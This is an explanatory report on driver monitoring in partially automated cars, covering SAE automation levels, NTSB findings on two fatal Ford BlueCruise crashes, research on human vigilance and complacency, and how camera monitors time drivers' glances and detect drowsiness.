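# The Human Role in Driver Monitoring: Attention, Readiness, Gaming and Meaningful Control

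## The driver's task in a semi-automated car

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge a driver's state, and it triggers a warning or a stronger response when the driver seems distracted or unfit to drive. Such systems are useful in any car, but they matter most in cars that steer and brake themselves for long stretches yet still depend on a person, because inattention no longer shows in the driving. Someone who looks down at a phone while steering by hand soon drifts toward the edge of the lane, and software that tracks the steering can detect the drift. Automated steering keeps the car in its lane whether the driver is watching the road, writing a message or asleep. Speed doesn't reveal inattention either once cruise control sets it, so the monitor has to observe the driver directly.

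### Partial and conditional automation

The standard scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation in all conditions). At Level 1, the car controls either its steering or its speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road at all times and notice what the car misses. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself within set limits, such as certain roads and speeds. The driver may look away but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. A Level 4 car also has limits, but it can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds.

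For the driver, the numbered levels of driving automation describe a division of labor more than a steady rise in capability. The division depends on who steers, who must notice a hazard, and who takes over when the automation cannot cope.

| | Partial automation (Level 2) | Conditional automation (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who steers and controls speed | The car | The car, within its set limits |
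| Who must notice a hazard | The driver, all the time | The car |
| Who is the fallback | The driver, often with no signal | The driver, after a takeover request |

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs two nighttime highway crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a car stopped in its lane. Both Fords were running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. In San Antonio in February 2024, one traveling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane. Eight days later in Philadelphia, the other, traveling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, hit a stopped Hyundai and drove it into a Toyota. Investigators found no braking or steering before impact in either crash, by the driver or by the car.

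The cars largely behaved as designed. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars, but it acts only when radar and camera together give high confidence in a hazard. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. In Philadelphia the sensors detected the stopped Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact.

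So at Level 2 the driver had to notice the stopped car, and no alarm would come in time. NTSB calculated that the Philadelphia driver could have had the Hyundai in view for about 5 seconds at her actual speed and nearly 8 at the speed limit, though a car ahead may have blocked part of that view. The drivers directly ahead of the two Fords both swerved around the obstacle, but one then lost control and hit the barriers.

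At Level 3, the driver in the same scene may legitimately be reading. The car has to detect the stopped vehicle and then brake, steer around it, or issue a takeover request early enough for the driver to look up, make sense of the road and act. The time budget is the interval between the request and the moment when it is too late to act. If the car never detects the obstacle, it issues no request and nobody is watching the road, which is why conditional automation demands much more of the sensors than partial automation does.

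Marketing language blurs this distinction. A "hands-free" car can still be a Level 2 car, as both Fords were, and its driver must then watch the road every second. The term for Level 3 is "eyes-off". General Motors, which already sells a hands-free system, is aiming for eyes-off highway driving from 2028, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Market to Reach USD 229.00 Billion by 2035* (2026), a press release from the market research firm DataM Intelligence.

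### Acting, supervising and being on call

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for at least three different jobs. A person who acts drives the car, and sees a stopped car ahead and brakes for it in one continuous activity. A person who supervises watches a machine drive, and has to see the stopped car, judge that the machine won't respond, and then step in. Ordinary driving doesn't require that judgment, which takes time because a car that is about to brake and one that isn't look the same from the driver's seat for the first second or two. A person on call neither drives nor supervises until the request arrives, and then has to work out what is happening on the road from scratch.

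NTSB describes the Level 2 driver as an "automation monitor", which is accurate but rather far from how most car buyers see their role. The word "driver" and the law's usual phrase about being responsible for the vehicle both cover all three jobs.

A driver's task can also change during a trip. BlueCruise needs visible lane markings on both sides, and where they run out the driver must switch from supervising to driving. Hands-free operation is available only on certain mapped highways, and above 80 mph the car switches to a mode in which the driver still supervises but must keep hands on the wheel. Small icons on the instrument panel show which mode is running.

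The driver's job determines what a monitor should check. If the driver is acting or supervising, it should check attention, which means taking in what the driving task requires at that moment. If the driver is on call, it should check readiness, the ability to take over and drive safely within the time available. A person absorbed in a film may still be ready despite paying no attention to the road. Someone staring at the road after six drinks is paying attention but isn't ready to drive safely.

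### What the sensors can and cannot see

Carmakers rely on three kinds of sensor.

- A torque sensor measures twisting force on the steering wheel; it can register that something is pulling on the wheel, but not whether that something is a hand, or where the driver is looking.
- A touch sensor in the rim registers contact without any need for force, so a light grip is enough, but it is just as blind to the eyes.
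- A camera facing the driver tracks the eyes and head and can tell roughly where the person is looking, but not whether the person has taken in what is there.

All of these monitoring methods measure a proxy for what matters, and how good the proxy is depends partly on the car's mode. In the Mach-E's hands-required mode, the car checks both steering torque and gaze. In hands-free mode, it needs torque only to start the system and then relies on the camera alone. Hands-free mode therefore reduces both the driver's physical involvement and the number of signals the car has about the driver.

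Ford built its camera system to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. The car had no system to detect that the Philadelphia driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the legal limit.

Driver monitoring is shifting from measuring steering to watching the driver's face. The NTSB had earlier pressed six carmakers that relied on steering-wheel torque alone to find a better method. Larkin (2026), in *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles*, reports the view of Smart Eye, an eye-tracking supplier, that steering and lane-keeping data are generally not enough to detect visual distraction. Smart Eye profits if regulators agree, but its reasoning on this point is sound because steering data reveal little about the driver when the car is steering itself.

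### How common these cars are

The figures depend on which features one counts. NTSB cites *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), a study by PARTS, which is a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In the study, 54% of model-year 2023 vehicles from nine large carmakers, excluding Tesla, had lane centering, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. NTSB treats cars with lane centering as capable of Level 2 because they also have adaptive cruise control. Collision Repair Mag's list of the study's figures also includes a separate entry for "active driving assistance", at 34%.

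The November 2026 report from NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* puts Level 2 active driving assistance at 50% of model-year 2025 vehicles, according to DataM Intelligence. This is a steep rise from the comparable earlier figure of 34%. Comparing it with the 54% would wrongly suggest a decline. Some of the rise may come from a change in who supplied data, since the list of contributors has grown to 13 carmakers and now includes Tesla.

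About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 automation, according to DataM Intelligence, which attributes the figure to the International Energy Agency. The share among all vehicles on the road is smaller. S&P Global's *What's really driving the aftermarket in 2026?* (2026) forecasts that just over 26 million vehicles in Europe will have Level 2 or above by the end of 2026, which is about 6% of all vehicles there. Level 3 remains much rarer. Counterpoint Research's *Global ADAS Penetration to Reach 94 Percent by 2035* (2026) describes several large carmakers turning instead to "Level 2+", an informal label for more capable partial automation, although it also describes Level 3 as regaining momentum in the United States and China. Partial automation, which requires the driver to supervise, will remain more common for years.

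None of these numbers measures how often people switch the automation on, and the crash data are weak too. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was running within the previous 30 seconds. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Much of this imbalance probably reflects differences in how carmakers learn of crashes. Most of Tesla's reports began with data transmitted by the cars, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum post nearly two weeks later. NTSB concluded that the database likely misses part of the problem.

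European law has moved faster than American law on driver monitoring. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) says that all new cars and vans sold in the EU must have an advanced driver distraction warning system from 7 July 2026. The same requirement has applied to new vehicle types since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) gives small-series and special-purpose vehicles two more years. The requirement covers manually driven cars as well as partially automated ones. The United States has no equivalent performance standard, and NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require effective monitors in all new cars capable of Level 2.

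### Who has a stake

Drivers gain comfort but keep the responsibility, and they now sit in front of a cabin camera. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* notes that privacy advocates are wary of these cameras. Other road users bear a risk they did not choose. The three people who died in San Antonio and Philadelphia were the drivers of the stopped cars, while both Ford drivers had minor injuries. Carmakers sell the convenience (Ford charges a subscription for hands-free driving) and have reason to worry that a monitor that warns too often will spoil it. Regulators have to decide how much of the design to prescribe. Insurers pay for the crashes, and in the United States they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which tests and rates the safeguards in partial automation.

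The IIHS compared Nissan and BMW vehicles that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, and found no lower crash rate with Level 2. The vehicles were from model years 2013 to 2019, so newer systems could do better. By contrast, NHTSA reports that automatic emergency braking is associated with 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. If partial automation is mainly a convenience, as the IIHS concluded, it has no large safety benefit to offset the harm from drivers who stop watching the road.

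### Three open questions

Gaze is the obvious thing to monitor in a supervising driver, though it is only a proxy for attention. For a driver on call, attention itself may be the wrong thing to monitor.

How can designers prevent gaming, in which drivers do what a monitor measures, on purpose or by habit, without supervising the car? Both Fords had a working camera monitor. Both drivers received at least one alert in the last half minute before impact, and the monitor classed both as attentive in the final seconds.

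Meaningful human control is, roughly, control in which the system responds to relevant human reasons and its actions trace back to a person who understands the system and can fairly answer for what it does. The requirement of understanding is harder to meet than it looks. The Mach-E's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but did not tell them that above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow for a stationary car.

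## Why people are poor supervisors of automation

In both BlueCruise crashes, NTSB found that the driver relied too heavily on the automation. The San Antonio driver was occupied with the car's infotainment system. In Philadelphia, the agency blamed alcohol impairment, speeding and a driver who had disengaged from the task, probably while using a phone. Research decades older than the cars predicts that even sober, well-meaning people will supervise automation badly.

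### From rare events to a late response

Supervising an automated car on a highway mostly means waiting for a problem that almost never occurs. Most trips require no intervention, so drivers get little feedback on how well they are watching. A driver who misses ten seconds of the road usually gets home as safely as one who sees all of it, and may conclude that the lapse didn't matter.

The longer people keep watch, the less likely they are to spot rare but relevant events, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement (*Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, 2026). *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation* (Cabrall, 2019) compared driving with the laboratory tasks that produce this effect. Supervising automation fits those tasks much better than ordinary driving does, because the watch is long and monotonous and the signals are rare, unpredictable in time and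 place, and need a quick response. Ordinary driving was an awkward match because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a signal in it or what the right response would be.

Drivers' trust in the automation also grows over weeks of uneventful drives, whereas their vigilance can decline within a single one. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman imagines a car that is supposed to stop at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver stays ready to brake at every one. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready to brake at the thousandth. This is usually called complacency, which *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes as a general expectation that the technology will work, held without knowing whether it will.

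Drivers turn to other tasks when they have less to do and less reason to worry. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating cues for drivers, cites a review in which people in automated cars reported about half the workload of manual driving. It also cites evidence that drivers of Level 2 cars sometimes take up other tasks as if their cars were Level 3.

When something goes wrong, these drivers respond late or not at all. In a 2009 study described in *Buzz Buzz*, drivers using automation reacted to critical events much later than manual drivers did, even with an audible takeover request. Koopman estimates that a driver who has tuned out may need tens of seconds to understand the scene again, but the Philadelphia driver had only about five seconds.

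### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out much of this argument for industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not automate. People must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

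Bainbridge thought the job that automation leaves to people was harder than the original one. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may be a novice again by the time they have to take over, when something has already gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. Operators who control a plant by hand also keep track of its current state. Building up that knowledge takes time, and some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do it. Someone who suddenly has to take over has very little information to act on.

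Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but it is unclear who would notice if the alarm failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

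The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practice, yet car buyers are given only a manual.

Skill decay is probably a smaller problem in cars than in plants for now, since most owners still do plenty of driving by hand. Keeping an up-to-date picture of the situation matters more in a car, because a driver has only seconds to rebuild it. Bainbridge held that a process that can fail within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A Level 2 car at highway speed doesn't meet that standard when it depends on the driver to notice a stopped vehicle.

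### Complacency in the laboratory

Bainbridge argued from other people's studies. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

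After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the failures than those with variable reliability. This was true even when the automation was constantly poor, so steady behavior seems to have been enough to make people check less.

When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This result may not carry over to Level 2 driving, even though watching is officially the driver's whole job there, because most drivers have other things within reach. Monitoring was also easier in the laboratory because failures happened far more often than they do on a highway. The researchers needed that many to measure detection over ten-minute blocks.

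A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Drift and choice

A driver can stop supervising without deciding to. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) describes how partial automation on a monotonous highway leaves drivers with so little to do that they become less able to respond to threats. Their minds wander, often while their eyes stay on the road, and they may not notice this the way they would notice picking up a phone to text.

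Texting and mind-wandering need different remedies. Rules, penalties and lockouts can discourage texting because they change what the driver stands to lose. They do little about mind-wandering, since a penalty can't deter something the driver doesn't notice. Reducing it calls for changes to the task itself, such as shorter spells of supervision or keeping the driver partly active. Mind-wandering is also harder to detect because, unlike a phone in the driver's lap, it isn't visible on camera.

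In practice, boredom often leads to distraction. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, people experiencing a vigilance decrement are vulnerable to both distraction and drowsiness, and are likely to turn from monitoring to something else. A driver who starts texting after forty dull minutes has chosen to do so, but was already bored. Taking the phone away would remove the worst distraction without relieving the boredom.

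### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues studied how distraction develops outside the laboratory. The researchers, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel and checked for them with a torque sensor.

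Analysts coded video of highway driving for visual-manual activity, which included handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating and grooming. They compared driving with Pilot Assist to unassisted driving. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which appeared to keep the automated steering engaged more continuously. Group C drove after the second, which made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent.

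The table gives the percentage of driving time that each group spent distracted in this sense.

| Group | Weeks 1–2, unassisted | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, unassisted | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

Volvo drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later became more distracted with it, as one would expect if trust takes time to grow. Drivers in group C were distracted for over 30% of their time using Pilot Assist from the beginning. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but for groups A and B this is true only of the second half of the month.

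Some of these percentages are based on very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, and group A's drivers used it for a total of one hour. Group C's figures are more reliable, based on 18 hours of use and then 7.9 hours, but its difference from unassisted driving in the second half was not statistically significant.

The study is not firm evidence that the software versions caused the differences between groups, or that the more urgent warnings made group C worse. The researchers had also changed whom they recruited, looking for people who drove a lot on highways, and how they trained them. Groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits, while group C heard about its benefits. Reagan and colleagues thought the software changes had probably influenced behavior, but they could not separate that influence from the effects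 of recruitment and training.

Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and may have preferred quiet stretches where they would have eaten anyway. The study did not measure crash risk. The researchers acknowledge that eating may well be safer with the automation on than off, though nobody has demonstrated this. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which drivers were told to stay alert for an unexpected failure, but took up other tasks and then did not recover when one occurred.

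### Is watching restful?

The halved workload ratings suggest that supervision is easy, if dull. But Reagan and colleagues cite on-road research by McDonnell and colleagues in which drivers with six weeks' experience of partial automation showed a higher workload with it than without it.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026), a simulator experiment, also suggests that passive monitoring is demanding. The experiment tested 38 licensed drivers with an average age of 28. The simulated car drove itself until a spoken message asked the driver to take over because of a pedestrian in the road or a crashed vehicle. Before the request, drivers did nothing else, held a conversation, or did a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two steps earlier. They rated their workload after each takeover, while sensors recorded skin conductance,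 heart rate and blood oxygenation at the front of the brain.

Drivers rated their workload higher when they had nothing else to do, although the researchers had expected the extra tasks to raise it. In the pedestrian scenario, the estimated score for mental demand was 3.9 with no task and 2.7 with the memory task, and the scores for effort were 3.5 and 2.2. Drivers also had more skin-conductance responses, a sign of arousal, with no task, and higher brain oxygenation in some of the comparisons. Heart-rate variability showed no reliable overall difference. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare hazard keeps people tense and unfocused, and that a structured task gives them something to focus on.

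The researchers arrived at this idea after seeing the results. They also offer a rival explanation, that drivers neglected the assigned tasks and watched the road instead. The skin-conductance evidence is weaker than it first appears. The number of responses per minute did not differ significantly, so longer no-task periods could explain the higher counts.

The design limits the conclusion further. A spoken takeover request makes the situation closer to Level 3 than Level 2, and the experiment had no manual-driving condition, so it can't show that monitoring is harder than driving. The order of the hazards was also not fully random. The extra tasks made no clear difference to how long the takeover maneuver lasted, but the researchers timed it from the driver's first input, so this measure excludes reaction time.

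### Does better automation make the problem smaller?

Better technology may not solve this problem. A car that fails less often needs its supervisor less often, but the supervisor also gets less practice and trusts the car more. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* reports what researchers call the lumberjack analogy, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people markedly worse at monitoring for failures and reacting to them.

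*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) gives a way to weigh these effects. It is mainly about test drivers in experimental vehicles, but the same arithmetic applies to owners. The rate of unhandled failures is the automation's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the supervisor doesn't handle. The numbers below are invented to show how these two factors combine.

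| Case | Failures needing the driver, per million miles | Share the driver misses | Unhandled failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Ten times fewer failures, much less attention | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Ten times fewer failures, slightly less attention | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| A hundred times fewer failures, no attention | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The same tenfold improvement can raise the total risk by half or cut it by half. It reduces the risk only if the share of failures the driver misses grows less than tenfold. If the driver misses 2% at first, that share can grow at most fiftyfold, so any improvement larger than that reduces the total risk even if the driver falls asleep. The worrying range is below that point, where the automation is reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention but still fails often enough to need that attention.

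Crash reports can't show where today's cars fall in that range, because they leave out the failures that drivers caught. The calculation is also per mile, and people may use better automation for more miles.

An average failure rate may also not show whether the driver can predict when the car will fail. Koopman argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows they always have to stop it themselves. BlueCruise's speed threshold creates a similar problem. A driver who has often felt the car slow for stopped traffic at 50 mph has little reason to suspect that it won't at 70.

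## How a monitor measures attention

Drivers who stop supervising often don't notice that they have stopped, so the car has to detect the lapse. Most camera monitors do this by estimating where the driver's eyes point and timing how long they stay off the road. Monitors start with the eyes because activities that take them off the road, such as texting, appear to be the most dangerous distractions, according to a study for the European Commission.

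### From camera image to gaze zone

A driver-facing camera usually works in near-infrared light, so it can film a face in the dark without dazzling the driver. Software finds the face in each image and locates landmarks such as the nose and the corners of the eyes. The spacing of these landmarks gives the head pose, which is the head's position and the direction it faces. The software then locates the pupils and estimates gaze direction, a line from the eyes into the cabin.

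A monitor that tracks only head pose would miss many glances. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of a European consumer program that rates new cars for safety, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A look down at the instrument panel is often a lizard movement. If dark sunglasses hide the eyes, a monitor that falls back on head pose can still detect owl movements but not lizard movements.

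To earn points from Euro NCAP, a monitor must work for drivers aged from about 16 to 80, for all skin tones, for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimeters, and in light from full daylight to near darkness. It is allowed to fail when the driver wears very dark sunglasses, a hat or thick eyelash makeup, as long as the car notifies the driver within ten seconds. Carmakers supply much of the evidence in a dossier, and test laboratories spot-check it.

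For *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) interviewed suppliers and fleet operators on behalf of a British government agency. Interviewees said that camera monitors had improved greatly in two to three years, partly because the machine-learning software had far more training images. Making the systems work for every driver was still difficult.

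The software then compares the driver's gaze direction with a map of the cabin. Ford divides the Mach-E into zones that include the front windshield, the instrument cluster, the upper and lower parts of the central console, the two front side windows and the footwells. Only gaze at the front windshield counts as attentive, so the timer counts a driver watching merging traffic through a side window as looking away.

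Ford's gaze tracking can be off by as much as 4.1 degrees, according to the NTSB. That is an error of 2.6 inches at the bottom edge of the windshield, about 36 inches from the eyes, and about 7 meters, or two lanes, on the road 100 meters ahead. The tracking is usually accurate enough to distinguish the windshield from a screen, but it can't show whether the driver is looking at a vehicle, or which one.

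The last step uses the sequence of gaze zones to classify the driver as attentive or inattentive. A timer runs while the gaze is outside the attentive zone, and the driver is still classified as attentive until the timer reaches its limit. The Mach-E also stores a confidence level for the classification on a five-point scale, but even a classification with a high score depends on the zones and the timing rule being right.

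### Rules for timing glances

A single-glance limit triggers a warning when one unbroken off-road glance lasts too long. Ford's limit is 5 seconds. The timer resets when the system detects a look at the road, and a single observation of 0.2 seconds is normally enough. A driver can therefore read a long message in four-second pieces, looking at the road in between, without triggering a warning.

An accumulated limit applies to the total time the driver looks away from the road over a longer period, such as 10 seconds in any 30. It also needs a setting for how long the driver must look back at the road to clear the count. If a quick look is enough, the rule has the same weakness as Ford's timer. If the look must be very long, ordinary checks of the mirrors and speedometer can add up to a warning.

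Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, two Swedish traffic researchers, developed an algorithm called AttenD that gives the driver a 2-second buffer. The buffer loses one second for each second the driver looks away. When the driver looks back, it refills at the same rate after a 0.1-second delay, which allows for the eyes and mind to adjust. The algorithm classifies the driver as distracted when the buffer is empty. Glances at the mirrors or speedometer don't drain the buffer for the first second, because driving requires them.

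Over repeated glances, the buffer runs down if each look away lasts longer than the following look at the road minus the 0.1-second delay. The table below shows how differently the rules respond to invented glance patterns. Each cell gives the time from the first look away until a warning, assuming that the buffer starts full and that a look at the road lasting under 2 seconds doesn't clear the accumulated count.

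| Glance pattern | 3.5-second limit on one glance | 10 seconds away within 30 | 2-second buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single 4-second look away | 3.5 s | Never | 2.0 s |
| 1.5 s away, 0.4 s on the road, repeated | Never | 12.4 s | 2.7 s |
| 1.5 s away, 1.7 s on the road, repeated | Never | 20.2 s | Never |

The buffer triggers fastest for a driver who barely looks up. It never triggers for a driver who looks away almost half the time but watches the road for slightly longer after each glance away. The accumulated limit does catch that driver, but by then a car at 70 mph has traveled about 0.4 miles. A carmaker has to combine rules to catch all of these patterns quickly.

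Stricter settings also produce more warnings about harmless glances. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) includes a drive on public roads during which the test driver notes irrelevant warnings. Euro NCAP may withhold points for a feature that causes serious acceptance problems.

### The thresholds now in use

The main published thresholds differ in what they count as well as in how long they allow.

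| Source | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise in the 2022 Mach-E | 5 s in one glance | Carmaker's choice |
| Euro NCAP, long distraction | 3 to 4 s in one glance | Earns rating points |
| Euro NCAP, short distraction | 10 s in total within 30 s | Earns rating points |
| EU distraction-warning regulation | 3.5 s in one glance from 50 km/h, 6 s from 20 km/h | Law for new cars |
| NHTSA guideline | 2 s in one glance | Voluntary advice on device design |

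NTSB gives the Euro NCAP limit for one glance as 3 seconds, but the current protocol lets the carmaker declare a value between 3 and 4 seconds. NTSB also describes the accumulated count as resetting after a 2-second look at the road. That figure doesn't appear in the distraction rules of the current protocol, or in those of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2025), the version that NTSB cites. Under the rules, the distraction ends when the driver has looked at the road long enough to interpret the situation fully, and the test procedure lets the carmaker declare how long that takes. Euro NCAP also accepts other methods of detecting repeated glances. Two cars with full points could therefore respond quite differently to the same driver.

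The EU regulation, 2023/2590, is narrower. According to a UK government memorandum, it times the driver's gaze within a defined area, where the driver may be looking at something distracting such as a handheld phone. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Seeing Machines' *Understanding Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, a guide from a monitor supplier, says that the gaze must stay in that area continuously, so repeated short looks don't count. A car can therefore satisfy the law with a timer that has the same basic weakness as Ford's. The rule is also spreading beyond Europe, as the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a version based on it in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

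NHTSA's 2-second limit comes from its 2013 guidelines for designing in-vehicle electronic devices. It covers how long a driver should have to look at a screen at a time, and was never a threshold for a monitor. A driver can keep every glance away from the road under 2 seconds and still see very little of the road.

### Eye closure and drowsiness

Gaze rules work only when the eyes are open, so a monitor also tracks the eyelids to detect drowsiness. The best-known measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are at least 80% closed. If a driver's eyes are that far closed for a total of 9 seconds in one minute, PERCLOS is 15%. It mainly reflects slow, drooping closures, since normal blinks last a fraction of a second. PERCLOS became a standard measure after sleep-deprivation experiments in the 1990s showed that it rose along with lapses in a reaction-time task.

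The software must first measure how far a particular driver's eyes normally open. 80% closed means a gap of 1.2 millimeters for a driver whose eyelids are 6 millimeters apart when alert, but 2.4 millimeters for one whose eyelids are 12 millimeters apart. Looking down also lowers the upper eyelids, so a driver reading a screen can look sleepy to a camera. In the picture the San Antonio car took of its driver 2 seconds before impact, the left eye appeared closed and the right partly open, but the gaze record suggests he was looking at the console display then.

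PERCLOS is an average, so it is slow to register a sudden lapse, and monitors also need to time single eye closures. Euro NCAP classes a closure of 1 to 2 seconds as a microsleep and one of 3 seconds or more as sleep. At 70 mph, a car travels just over 300 feet in 3 seconds. For drowsiness that builds more slowly, the protocol lets the carmaker use PERCLOS or any other suitable measure, provided it detects the drowsiness by the time the driver passes level 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point scale on which people rate their own sleepiness. The monitor may take up to ten minutes at the start of a journey to learn what is normal for the driver.

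Many cars have long detected drowsiness from the driver's steering. Deans and colleagues describe systems that look for steering movements typical of fatigue and combine them with the time of day and the length of the drive. Ford's Driver Alert System is one example, but it works only while the driver is steering, so it doesn't work in hands-free mode.

### San Antonio, second by second

The San Antonio crash shows how a timing rule can undermine accurate gaze data. The Mach-E's monitor recorded where the driver was looking during the last 5 seconds before the crash, and its record was apparently correct. He had been following directions on the console display to a charging station.

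The table applies Ford's timer and the AttenD buffer to the glances that NTSB lists, assuming that 5 seconds before impact the timer is at zero and the buffer is full.

| Seconds before impact | Gaze | Ford's timer at the end (limit 5 s) | Buffer at the end (distracted at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0–3.6 | Display, 1.4 s | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3.6–3.2 | Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3.2–1.6 | Display, 1.6 s | 1.6 | 0 |
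| 1.6–1.2 | Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.2–0.2 | Display, 1.0 s | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.2–0 | Road, 0.2 s | 0 | 0.1 |

The driver looked at the display for 4 of the 5 seconds, but Ford's timer never came close to its limit. Each look at the road reset it, and the car recorded him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Neither Euro NCAP's limit on one glance nor the EU's would have triggered a warning in these 5 seconds, and each glance at the display was within NHTSA's guideline. (An earlier chapter of the NTSB report puts the total time on the road at no more than 0.4 seconds, but the glances in its list add up to 1 second.)

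The buffer empties 0.9 seconds into the second look at the display, 2.3 seconds before impact, when the car was about 250 feet from the Honda. NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision, just after drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. The participants were driving manually, so they were probably quicker than a driver taking over from automation. A first warning 2.3 seconds before impact would probably have come too late to prevent the San Antonio crash.

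A stricter rule would have made more difference earlier. The driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after looking away for at least 5 seconds, so the glance that triggered the later alert began at least 13 seconds before impact. A 2-second buffer would have run out at least 11 seconds before impact, about when the Honda first came into clear view on the straight road, 1,300 feet ahead. Even a 3-second limit would have triggered a warning with at least 10 seconds left.

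It is less clear that he would have acted on it. He was looking mainly at the display again within 3 seconds of the later alert, and he told Ford he didn't recall any alerts.

Applying an accumulated limit requires reconstructing the driver's glances from incomplete data. NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It counts the final 4 seconds and adds 5 to 8 seconds for each of the two alerts, because the records don't show whether each alert came after 5 or 8 seconds of looking away. This slightly overstates what the records prove. The earlier alert came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the glance that triggered it happened before the 30-second period began. Counting only the time within that period gives at least 10 to 13 seconds. The true figure may well be higher, since the car didn't record shorter glances before the final 5 seconds.

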